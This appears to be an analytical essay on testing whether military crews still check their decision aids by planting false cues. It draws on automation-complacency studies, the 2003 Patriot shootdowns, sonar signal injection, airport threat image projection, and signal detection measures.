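# Planting false cues in live military operations to test whether crews still check their decision aids

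## What planted cues are and why crews' checking is hard to observe

A planted cue is a false item that a tester puts into what a military crew sees, to find out whether the crew recognises it as false. The proposal to plant cues in live operations (real tasks, with real sensors and real consequences) is a response to the spread of decision aids. These are software tools that alert a crew, identify an object or recommend an action, but leave the decision to a person. An aid is worth having only if it is usually right. But a crew whose aid is usually right rarely has reason to disagree with it, so the crew's commander rarely has a chance to learn whether anyone still would when the aid is wrong.

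An air-defence crew's decision aid might label a radar track as an incoming missile. The operator accepts the label, and the battery destroys what turns out to be a missile. The operator may have compared the track's height, speed and origin with the label before accepting it, or he may have relied on the label alone. The engagement record is the same either way, however many times the label is correct, so only a wrong label can reveal whether the operator is checking.

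A console can log indirect signs of checking, such as how long an operator took and whether he opened the track's details. But a long pause may mean thought or distraction, and an operator can open the details without considering them. Interviews after the watch depend on his memory of a few seconds that seemed uneventful to him. With a planted cue, the tester knows the right answer beforehand and can measure the crew's catch rate, which is the share of false cues the crew recognises before acting on them.

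### Synthetic targets, wrong recommendations and withheld cues

A synthetic target is a displayed object that does not exist, such as an extra aircraft track over empty sea. A wrong recommendation, or seeded error, is false advice about a real object, as when the tester makes the aid label an airliner hostile. With a withheld cue, the aid detects a real object, but the tester suppresses the alert to see whether the crew finds the object unaided.

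Planted cues can test two habits, which human factors specialists call compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the aid alerts, and reliance is relaxing when it stays silent. Synthetic targets and false alarms about real objects test compliance, while withheld cues test reliance. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues made much the same distinction between incorrect and missing advice, and looked at how people cope with the first failure of either kind after a long run of correct automation. A crew could well be good at overruling a bad label but poor at noticing a missing one, so how often it catches wrong recommendations would be a weak guide to what it does when the aid stays silent.

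The withheld cue is the most dangerous of the three because it hides something real. When a crew fails to see through a synthetic target, harm follows only if somebody acts on it, and the tester can delete the track. When a crew misses a real object because the tester has suppressed its alert, the object keeps approaching, and harm follows if nobody acts. Only the tester knows about the danger, and he has to restore the alert early enough for the crew to use it. A wrong recommendation can create the same danger if it labels a hostile aircraft friendly. A tester could avoid this hazard by planting only false alarms about harmless objects, but he would never learn whether the crew would notice a real threat labeled harmless.

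### Complacency in the laboratory

Planted cues are meant to expose complacency, which is checking an aid less than its real error rate and the stakes warrant. Some decline in checking is sensible when an aid has proved reliable, so nobody can call a crew complacent without some idea of how often the aid errs and how serious an error would be.

Research on the problem began before decision aids were common. In the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay to search for German submarines. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that these observers were trained and motivated, yet missed more signals as the watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect with a simulated display, and found that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of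 a two-hour session. In many later experiments of this kind, the observers could see and hear signals as well at the end as at the start, but had become less willing to report them. Part of the apparent lapse may therefore have been a reasonable response to learning how rare signals were.

Experiments on complacency add an automated monitor, which people are supposed to check. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the standard experiment. Forty people worked on a desktop flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system gauges and dealt with malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low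 and high every ten minutes for others.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a technical report from the same laboratory, gives the details of what appears to be the first of the paper's two experiments. The researchers tested 24 adults and scheduled 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block. At high reliability the routine caught 14 (87.5 percent) and left two to the participant. At low reliability it caught nine (56.25 percent) and left seven. The participants knew that the routine was fallible and that supervising it was part of their job. One group's automation had constant reliability and the other's varied. The groups did not differ significantly in the opening block, but in each of the next eleven the constant-reliability group caught significantly fewer of the automation's failures. The variable-reliability group was catching more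 than 80 percent after the fourth block. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the other group.

Within the constant-reliability group, people who had seven failures to find in every block did no better than people who had two, so the number of failures cannot explain the result. The routine's steadiness seems to have made them less vigilant. This gives planted cues some theoretical support, since they would make an aid's apparent reliability less constant. The support is weak, however, because a routine that alternates between high and low reliability every ten minutes is very different from an aid that is given a deliberate error once a month.

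The second result was that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whatever the automation's reliability. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reached the same conclusion in their review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A crew with one quiet screen and nothing else to do may therefore pass a test that it would fail on a busy night.

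It is unclear how far this finding carries over to a warship or a missile battery. The participants were not crews, a missed malfunction hurt nobody, and an aid that fails once in eight cases would not stay in service long. Parasuraman and his co-workers suspected that complacency would limit performance even with automation that was at least 99 percent reliable, but the experiment did not test automation that reliable.

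*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence that expert users also rely too heavily on AI, especially just outside their own speciality. In one study it cites, experienced software developers who supervised coding agents took an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its unit tests was correct. The US health research agency AHRQ describes a similar problem for doctors, who can lose the effort an AI tool was meant to save if they check its output thoroughly. Both sources draw on other people's research, and neither tests professionals in a controlled trial with deliberately wrong advice. Air-defence crews also often cannot go back and look again, whereas programmers and doctors usually can.

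### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented military case of misplaced reliance on a decision aid is from the invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's radar display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. No reply came, most probably because of a power failure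 that the Tornado's crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the track once the aircraft's path changed.

The crew had made a check, but it misled them, and they did not doubt the label. The British board of inquiry found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had concentrated on generic threats at the expense of recognising false alarms. It also found that the classification criteria were far too broad for the threat from Iraq, that identification codes were missing, and that poor communications had left the battery without a wider picture of the airspace. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command had concluded that the crew fired within the rules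 of engagement and without negligence.

The loss of a US Navy F/A-18, described in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), happened differently. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. After the Tornado loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before any launch. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries below him were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. One launcher fired, and its interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found none, and homed on the F/A-18.

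Neither error was deliberate, but both closely resemble planted cues. The Tornado was a real aircraft with a false label, which is what a wrong recommendation would present. The track that led to the loss of the F/A-18 showed an object that did not exist, as a synthetic target would, and the pilot died despite a safeguard that commanders had added days earlier.

The shootdowns also show that a successful engagement is weak evidence that the crew checked its display. US Patriot units fired in eleven engagements during the campaign. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts all nine as successful. The crews in those nine had the same training and culture of trust as the crews in the two shootdowns. If the Tornado's transponder had answered, the battery would not have fired, and nobody would have remarked on that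 crew's trust in its display. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory body to the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attack but did not match the conditions of the campaign, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were nine missile engagements.

Hawley had warned the Army about this in 1992, so he has a stake in the story. The official findings support his main point, that the crews did what the Army had taught them. They also give reason to doubt that planted cues would have prevented the losses. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the Army did not act on this evidence or make sure it reached the crews. It could easily have treated a low catch rate from planted cues the same way.

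The Army afterwards added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Even so, Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

### Decision aids in service in 2026

Patriot remains in service, and newer aids play a much larger part in targeting, notably the US Maven Smart System. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how Maven grew from a 2017 project for sorting drone footage into a platform that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence, picks out possible targets and offers a commander options for striking them. US forces have used it in the war with Iran. The Hungarian outlet Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026)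 reported that a Pentagon letter in March called for Maven to be integrated across the armed forces by September.

GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), drawing on the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, puts Maven's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before large language models were added and 5,000 after. Five thousand a day is one about every 17 seconds, though how long each user has depends on how many people share the work. Newsmax cites a lower figure for actual strikes, an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, of 300 to 500 targets a day once the Iran campaign had settled down.

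Public information about how users check Maven is largely assurances and anecdote. Palantir, the main contractor, says that people select and approve every target, and the US military says that commanders always make the final call. These assurances don't establish what a person looks at before approving a target. Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, was won over, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" though he could see little of why the machine had flagged each item. His experience may be typical, but he is only one man, and the clicks alone could not show whether the suggestions he accepted were sound. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may produce results faster than people can authenticate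 them.

Operational results do not show whether crews check their aids. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that the system has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Even good accuracy figures would measure the combined performance of the aid and its users. To judge the users, one would want to know how often they reject a suggestion and how often they are right to do so.

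These public accounts of Patriot and Maven do not document any programme that plants wrong recommendations in live military operations. They cannot rule one out, because they cover only two systems and a force that ran such a programme would have good reason to keep it secret. The closest thing in them is advice about training. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot simulations include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", a phrase Hawley quotes from the board's otherwise classified report. Planted signals have been used in sonar watches and airport baggage screening, but a false contact or a false bomb is simpler than false advice about a real aircraft.

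### Peacetime watch, patrol under threat, combat

Planted cues can be tolerable in one kind of live operation and reckless in another. On a peacetime watch, such as routine surveillance of national airspace, nearly every track is harmless, the crew can usually telephone someone before acting, and using weapons requires several permissions. A crew that falls for a planted cue will probably raise an alarm or send an aircraft to look. That does some harm, and could do a great deal near a tense border, but there is normally time to call off the response.

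A patrol under threat has the same long quiet hours, but an enemy may appear during them. The radar observers over the Bay of Biscay flew such patrols. The crew may have its weapons ready, and a real contact can appear while the tester's false one is still on the screen. Withholding a cue is much harder to defend here than on a peacetime watch, because the hidden object may be the one the patrol went out to find.

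In combat, the margin can shrink to the one minute that the Patriot crew had. To remove a false track, a tester would have to notice the crew's mistake, intervene and reach everyone who had seen the track within that minute. The grade of operation can also change during a test. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns, described air-defence duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A cue planted during a quiet period may therefore still be in place when an emergency begins.

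Planting cues is therefore safer on a peacetime watch, but the laboratory results suggest that this is a poor place to look for complacency. People in those experiments checked their automation well when they had nothing else to do, but neglected it when they had other tasks to handle. A commander who saw a high catch rate on a calm peacetime night would still have to guess how the same crew behaves with a full screen, several voices on the radio and a minute to decide.

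## Sonar watches and airport X-ray screening, where planted signals have been tried

Sonar operators and airport baggage screeners spend most of their working hours searching when there is no target to find. In both jobs, researchers have used artificial signals to keep people searching and to measure how well they search. The sonar evidence comes from experiments. Most of the figures come from airports, because they plant false weapons in live work every day, on a scale that a military crew could hardly match.

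### Artificial signals on a sonar watch

A sonar operator on a warship watches a display for the trace of a submarine. Mackie (1967), in *Human Factor Problems in Anti-Submarine Warfare*, summarized nine years of research for the US Navy on this job. Targets were rare, the work was often monotonous, and operators on routine watches got almost no feedback, so an operator who missed a submarine would usually never find out. Mackie thought the most important subjective influence on detection was the operator's personal standard for which echoes are worth investigating. Operators usually don't report an echo that falls short of their standard, so nobody else on the ship gets to judge it.

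Artificial signals address both the rarity of targets and the lack of feedback. The operator has more to find, and the tester, who knows where each signal is, can tell him whether he found it. Garvey, Taylor and Newlin worked on the idea in 1959, and in 1964 Wilkinson studied artificial signals as an aid to an inspection task. General research on vigilance also gave reason to expect they would help. According to a National Academies review, people detect signals faster and more accurately when signals come more often, and people who start with frequent signals keep doing better than others in later sessions, even if signals become rare. Telling people their results also helps. The review recommended better displays, protection from heat and cold, and training for tank crews, but it did not suggest planting signals.

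Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, ran four experiments to see whether people doing sonar tasks would detect targets sooner if the experimenters injected artificial signals and gave feedback on performance. Detection was markedly better in all four. The advantage generally grew as the watch went on, when watchkeepers without such help tend to get worse. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators and prototype displays for an advanced sonar.

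Mackie and colleagues showed that the higher rate of signals could not by itself explain the improvement. They analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence he requires before reporting one. Someone who merely requires less evidence will find more targets but also raise more false alarms. The participants' reporting threshold fell, but they also detected targets more efficiently. They spent significantly more time looking at the search display, which probably accounts for part of that gain. False alarms rose modestly, but the researchers judged the increase tolerable because participants found targets so much sooner and quickly recognised most of their false alarms and reported them as such.

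The treatment combined injected signals with feedback, so the main results do not show what either would achieve alone. A commander who injected signals but never told the crew how they had done could not count on the same benefit.

Whether the extra false alarms are tolerable when a method makes operators readier to report depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and naval crews have disagreed about that. *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting* (Wylie and Mackie, 1972) reports how 99 officers and 119 sonar operators, mostly from 20 destroyers, ranked 17 peacetime and wartime scenarios. They were very consistent about where missing a submarine would be most serious. When they ranked the scenarios by the harm a false contact would do, 55 percent put the wartime scenarios at the top, 28 percent put them at the bottom, and 17 percent followed no pattern.

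### How far the method went towards the fleet

In their summary of the 1994 experiments, Mackie and colleagues mention neither a trial at sea nor adoption by a navy. The work came no closer to operational use than the prototype displays. In an earlier programme, Mackie's firm studied how sonar operators performed at sea and recorded submarine echoes there for later tests and training, but none of the report titles he lists is about planting signals in a live watch. A navy may have adopted the method without saying so.

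The Navy had the means to create false contacts. For a second part of their study, Wylie and Mackie took realistic targets from the target simulator of the Navy's SQS-26 sonar. They prepared 72 sequences of six sonar pulses each. Forty-eight contained a simulated target, and the other 24 contained only noise and reverberation. Eighteen experienced operators worked through all 72 in a session of about three hours, and again the following week.

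The operators received the same material in both weeks, but with a different explanation. In the first week, civilian researchers asked them to report whatever they would on routine operations aboard ship. In the second, a Navy commander in uniform told them that the previous session had been practice. He described the material as recently acquired data connected with the Soviet submarine threat and said it was extremely important to identify every valid contact. The answer booklets now had security markings.

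The operators did better when they believed this. With changing-frequency sonar pulses, false reports fell by 50 percent and correct reports by only 4 percent. With constant-frequency pulses, false reports fell by 31 percent and correct reports rose by 20 percent. Their range estimates also improved by 19 percent. All the operators had the low-pressure session first, so practice may explain some of the gain, although nobody had told them which of their reports were right.

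In the 1994 experiments, injected signals and feedback made people readier to report a contact, whereas in 1972 the belief that the data were real and important made operators more cautious. Both treatments improved people's ability to tell targets from noise. The 1972 result also suggests a risk for live planting. If a crew comes to assume that an odd contact is probably a test, it may judge real contacts as loosely as the operators did in the first week.

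The US submarine force has also used recorded signals for testing outside live watches. The Naval Submarine League, an American association that promotes the submarine service, describes a survey that a senior chief at the Office of Naval Intelligence developed to measure proficiency against an absolute standard. The survey used lofargrams, which chart the frequencies in a sound over time, from real submarine engagements. This gives the tester realistic signals with known answers, and no false contact enters a live watch. Such a survey can measure skill, but it cannot show much about whether an operator is still looking carefully in the fourth hour of an ordinary night watch.

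### Threat image projection at the checkpoint

Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real baggage during screening. Many airports around the world use it. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works for carry-on bags.

When a bag goes through the X-ray machine, its image appears on the screener's display. In 1 to 4 percent of cases, the software adds a prerecorded image of a prohibited item at a random position in the picture. Screeners know that this happens, but not when. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added one. If it had, the screener must examine the bag again without the false item, since the bag could still contain a real weapon. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or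 test it for traces of explosive.

A screener who does not react within a set time gets a message that he has missed a projected item, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. The system thus tells the screener about the test whether he passes or fails, and records a hit or a miss. Disclosure is easy because the software has altered only one picture on one screen. A false track that several units can see would be harder to withdraw.

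Hold baggage screening allows a more elaborate test. Many hold baggage screeners work away from the passengers and never see the luggage itself, so the software can show them an X-ray image of an entire bag that is not on the belt. Some of these images show a bag with a bomb in it, and others show a harmless bag. Cabin baggage screeners can see the luggage beside them and would notice that the bag was missing.

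The harmless bags let an airport measure false alarms as well as hits. Without them, a screener could achieve a high hit rate by stopping nearly every bag, and the airport could not tell. In cabin screening, rejecting a bag with no projected item may be a mistake, but the screener may also have found a real weapon or a bottle of water over the size limit. Buser and colleagues had only total counts of such rejections, so they could not calculate a false-alarm rate. Hofer and Schwaninger found that individual screeners flagged between 0 and 19 percent of ordinary cabin bags, so two screeners with the same hit rate may be doing the job very differently.

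The European Union requires extra training for screeners whose scores on planted images fall below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners based on their scores.

### The low-prevalence effect

Airports project false threats partly because people are worse at finding things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that people often miss rare items in visual searches, and Wolfe and other co-workers later found the same in newly trained airport screeners. The effect differs from the decline in vigilance that Mackworth measured, which develops over the course of a watch, because it can affect someone who has just started searching.

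A screener who has examined thousands of bags without finding a bomb has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. He may then end his search sooner or want stronger evidence before he stops the belt. His expectation is almost certainly correct for any single bag, but it makes him more likely to miss a bomb when there is one.

Projection makes threats artificially common. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the software added a false threat to 2.9 percent of bags. Screeners could therefore expect to see false threats regularly, even though they might never see a real bomb. They also learned immediately whether they had found each false threat, which may help keep them motivated.

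Their study measured how informative the resulting scores are. It did not compare these screeners with a group who worked without projected items, so it cannot show how much the projected items improve detection of real weapons. The closest support for such an improvement in a comparable task comes from the sonar work, where Mackie and colleagues compared performance with and without injected signals.

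Buser and colleagues repeat a warning from Schwaninger's earlier work that screeners who see threats only as projections may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system displays a message that it added nothing. That message should make them more suspicious, because whatever they saw was really in the bag. Partly for this reason, the researchers want airports to keep running covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. A military unit would make the equivalent mistake if it took the absence of a test as proof that nothing was wrong.

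### How many test images make a reliable score

Buser and colleagues analysed four years of cabin screening at one European airport, from July 2015 to June 2019. Their data contained 1,199,838 projected items and the responses of 728 screeners. At a planting rate of 2.9 percent, that implies roughly 41 million bag images.

The first concern was reliability, or whether a screener would get a similar score from a different set of test images. The software chooses items and positions at random, so one screener may get an obvious gun in an almost empty bag and another a bomb half hidden behind a laptop. With only a few tests each, the difference between their scores could be due to luck. In classical test theory, each score is a true score plus a random error, and reliability is the share of the variation between people's scores that comes from differences in their true scores. At a reliability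 of 0.7, 70 percent of the variation reflects real differences and the rest is error.

To estimate how reliable the scores were, the researchers grouped each screener's tests into consecutive pairs. They randomly put one test from each pair into one set and the other into a second set, so that both sets were spread over the same period, and calculated a hit rate for each set. If the scores were reliable, screeners who did well on one set would also do well on the other. They calculated the correlation between the two sets across all screeners, repeated the procedure 10,000 times and averaged the correlations.

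That correlation describes a test of only half the available length, and a longer test is more reliable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, predicts by how much:

r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of the original test, and r₂ is the reliability of a test k times as long. In the first half-year, for example, 93 projected items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Raising the predicted reliability to 0.8 takes about 1.7 times as many items, so the researchers put the requirement at 159. Reaching 0.9 takes almost four times the original 93.

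Buser and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the reliability they measured using different numbers of items, and the two agreed closely in all eight half-years. They made the comparison because the formula might have failed here. It assumes a far more uniform test than projection provides, since screeners see different items in different bags and their skill can change over six months. The table gives the number of projected items each screener needed.

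| Reliability | First half-year | Eighth half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The study's headline figure of about 100 items is enough for a reliability of 0.7 in periods when the average hit rate was below 90 percent. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. An average screener encountered 345 projected items in six months, more than the average of 214 needed for 0.8 but fewer than the 481 needed for 0.9. A military crew that encountered one planted cue a month would take almost 18 years to reach 214.

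The number of tests required doubled over the four years because of a ceiling effect. As the average hit rate approached its maximum, the screeners' scores bunched together. Random error shrank, but real differences between screeners shrank faster, so it took more tests to tell a good screener from a very good one. In the last half-year, 82 percent of screeners had too few tests for a reliability of 0.8, and none had enough for 0.9.

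The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognize the images. Each of the airport's two kinds of machine had a library of about 1,000 images, showing about 250 threat objects in four views each. The airport says it replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. At the average rate, a screener who stayed for all four years would have been shown about 2,760 images, enough to see many of them more than once. Buser and colleagues could not separate skill from familiarity. They advise airports to replace more of the easy images as the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

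The earlier study by Hofer and Schwaninger suggests that both the design and the length of a test matter. They followed 333 cabin screeners for seven months and compared each one's hit rate on odd and even days. The correlation was only 0.33 over the full seven months. For 74 hold-baggage screeners, it was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. Hit rates in the cabin group were close to the maximum. The hold test was harder and showed each bomb in bags of graded difficulty, always at the same place in a given bag. Testers who can set the difficulty of their planted cues in this way should need fewer of them.

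### Whether a good score predicts a real find

Screeners who are consistently good at finding projected bombs might not be good at finding real ones. Real bombs are too rare at airports to check this, so Buser and colleagues used the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport sent people through its checkpoints with guns, knives, bombs and other prohibited items in their baggage. The screeners found the item in 79 percent of these tests.

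The researchers compared each covert test result with the same screener's average hit rate on projected items in the six months before and after the test. They adjusted for the type of item, the checkpoint, the X-ray machine and the test's difficulty. A projection score one standard deviation higher went with nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. That would correspond to a rise from a 79 percent chance of finding the item to about 85 percent. The link is clear but moderate, and it is not strictly a prediction because the scores included items shown after the covert test.

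The difficulty of the covert test made a larger difference. The odds of finding an item in the hardest group were about an eighth of those in the easiest. A military crew's measured catch rate would likewise depend heavily on how subtle the tester made the false cues. A commander could compare two crews, or one crew in two years, only if he knew that the cues were equally hard to recognize as false.

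Screeners also detected a larger share of projected items than of real items in covert tests. Buser and colleagues therefore warn against reading a score of 90 percent as a 90 percent chance of finding a real threat. They consider the score useful for comparing screeners or following performance over time. They cite a 2017 study by Mitroff and co-workers that found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert tests in one data set and none in another. The new result is based on far more projected items but comes from a single airport.

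### Images that do not look real

One reason projected items are easier to find may be that some of them look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger reported that screeners rated 34 percent of images from an international airport as having a visible flaw or showing an implausible scenario. A false bomb might appear to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an odd angle among items that were all lined up with the tray.

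Only 8 percent of the images were unconvincing when the software placed the item inside a bag or suitcase, compared with 65 percent when it placed the item among loose things in a tray. An ordinary bag contains many overlapping objects, which help disguise a poor fit.

Screeners have said that they sometimes detect a projected item because it looks artificial. If that happened often, their scores would measure how well they recognise the software's mistakes. The same three researchers tested this in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). They gave 83 professional screeners a simulated screening task with 600 images from the earlier study, each shown both with and without its false item. Screeners found badly aligned items more often. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were not significantly easier to find.

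Such misalignment affected about one image in six, and its overall effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimated that without it the miss rate at the airport would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent. The estimate covers misalignment alone and comes from a simulation in which a quarter of the images contained a threat, far more than at a real checkpoint. Still, it suggests that a test can contain many imperfect images and remain useful.

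This reassurance may not extend to military displays. A planted aircraft track could have telltale signs, such as an unnaturally smooth path or no trace on a second sensor. A crew that learned to recognise these signs would catch planted tracks at an excellent rate without examining the aid's advice any more closely. Airports can detect this problem by comparing projection scores with the results of covert tests that use real objects. A military tester would need a similar independent check, and it is harder to see what that would be.

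### Finding a target and rejecting advice

Sonar and baggage screening show that planted signals can improve watchkeeping and, in large numbers, yield meaningful scores. They do not test whether a crew can recognise a false cue from its decision aid, which is what a commander most wants to know. An airport screener passes by reporting the false bomb as a threat, whereas a crew shown a synthetic target passes by recognising that it is false. The airport's hit rate therefore counts how often people take a convincing fake for the real thing, which would be a failure in the military test.

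The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues also had no aid to disagree with, because neither type of X-ray machine had automated explosive detection. The sonar experiments, too, measured how people searched a display. Finding a bomb that nobody pointed out shows that a screener was looking, but not that he would overrule a machine that wrongly classified a bag as dangerous or harmless.

The evidence applies better to tests of reliance, in which the aid gives no cue. A crew that still searches its raw sensor picture is doing much the same work as a screener. A tester could add a synthetic object to that picture, stop the aid from flagging it and record whether anyone noticed. This would test some of the same behaviour as withholding a real cue without hiding a real danger, although somebody might act on the false object.

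In the sonar results, injected signals and feedback made people readier to report a target, which is useful when the main danger is missing a submarine. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was too ready to believe it had found a target. Practice at spotting false missiles, with praise for every missile reported, could make that error more likely. A test of compliance would have to reward the crew for rejecting false labels, and include enough true labels that the crew could not pass by rejecting everything.

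A checkpoint also differs from a missile battery in the time available and the consequences of a mistake. A bag can wait on the belt while the screener looks again, and if he raises a false alarm, a colleague searches it and the passenger loses a few minutes. Screeners at the airport in the study usually changed position about every 20 minutes, and examining images was their main task while they were at the X-ray display. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how an air-defence crew would treat a false label when the crew has other work to do and the object on its screen keeps moving.

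## What planted cues can measure and how many a crew would need

A crew could catch every false cue by rejecting everything its aid recommends, so the tester needs to know how often the crew rejects correct advice as well as wrong advice.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The sonar researchers used signal detection theory, which sorts a crew's decisions into four kinds. If the aid's recommendation is wrong, rejecting it is a hit and accepting it is a miss. If the recommendation is right, rejecting it is a false alarm by the crew and accepting it is correct. The hit rate is the crew's catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right recommendations the crew rejects. With a withheld cue, a hit means finding the object unaided, and a false alarm means reporting an object that isn't there.

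Crews need to be judged on both how often they catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that each crew receives 40 recommendations a week and 0.5 percent of them are wrong. That is 2,080 recommendations a year, about 10 of them wrong. Crew A and Crew B both catch 80 percent of the wrong ones, but Crew A rejects 5 percent of the right ones, or about 100 a year, while Crew B rejects 40 percent, or about 830. If some of those are warnings of real attacks, Crew B endangers itself even though its catch rate matches Crew A's. Even Crew A rejects about twelve right recommendations for every wrong one it catches, because right ones are so much more common.

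The usual measure of sensitivity, or how well someone tells wrong advice from right, combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Crew A's d′ is about 2.5 and Crew B's is about 1.1. A crew that rejected advice at random would have a d′ of 0. The response threshold is how much evidence of a mistake a crew needs before it rejects a recommendation. A common measure of it is c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Crew A's c is about 0.4 and Crew B's is about −0.3. Crew A's higher c means it is more reluctant to overrule the aid.

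A catch rate can change a great deal when only the threshold has moved. The economist Li Gan and Eric Gan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, give a numerical example in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). Their model organisation, working without its automated checker, detects 50.0 percent of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. With the same skill, it detects 78.9 percent at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. A commander who saw only the catch rate would think his people had become much better at checking.

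Measuring the false-alarm rate requires ordinary work rather than planted errors, and somebody must establish afterwards which recommendations were right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both kinds of evidence to assess an AI tool that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to estimate how many the tool finds, and had people review what it flagged in 60 unaltered papers to see how many of the flags were justified. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. He did not measure false alarms, so it is hard to say how good that score is.

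### Estimating the errors that nobody noticed

A commander would also like to know how many real errors got past a crew. Software testers have had a method for this since the 1970s. They plant known faults in a program, have someone who doesn't know where they are search for faults, and see what share of the planted ones he finds. If real faults are equally hard to find, he has found about the same share of those:

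total real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found

In an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. Dividing 219 by 0.73 gives 300 real faults, so 81 remain. The same calculation applies to a crew. If one of the invented crews catches 33 of 42 planted cues in a year (79 percent) and eight real errors, it probably met about ten real errors and accepted two.

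In 1970, Gerald Weinberg suggested planting bugs to train and motivate programmers, an idea he borrowed from military radar surveillance. Radar operators could spend eight hours watching for very rare events, and he wrote that such systems routinely added artificial ones to keep operators alert and to estimate how well each operator performed. Like the false bombs at airports, those artificial aircraft tested only whether an operator was searching.

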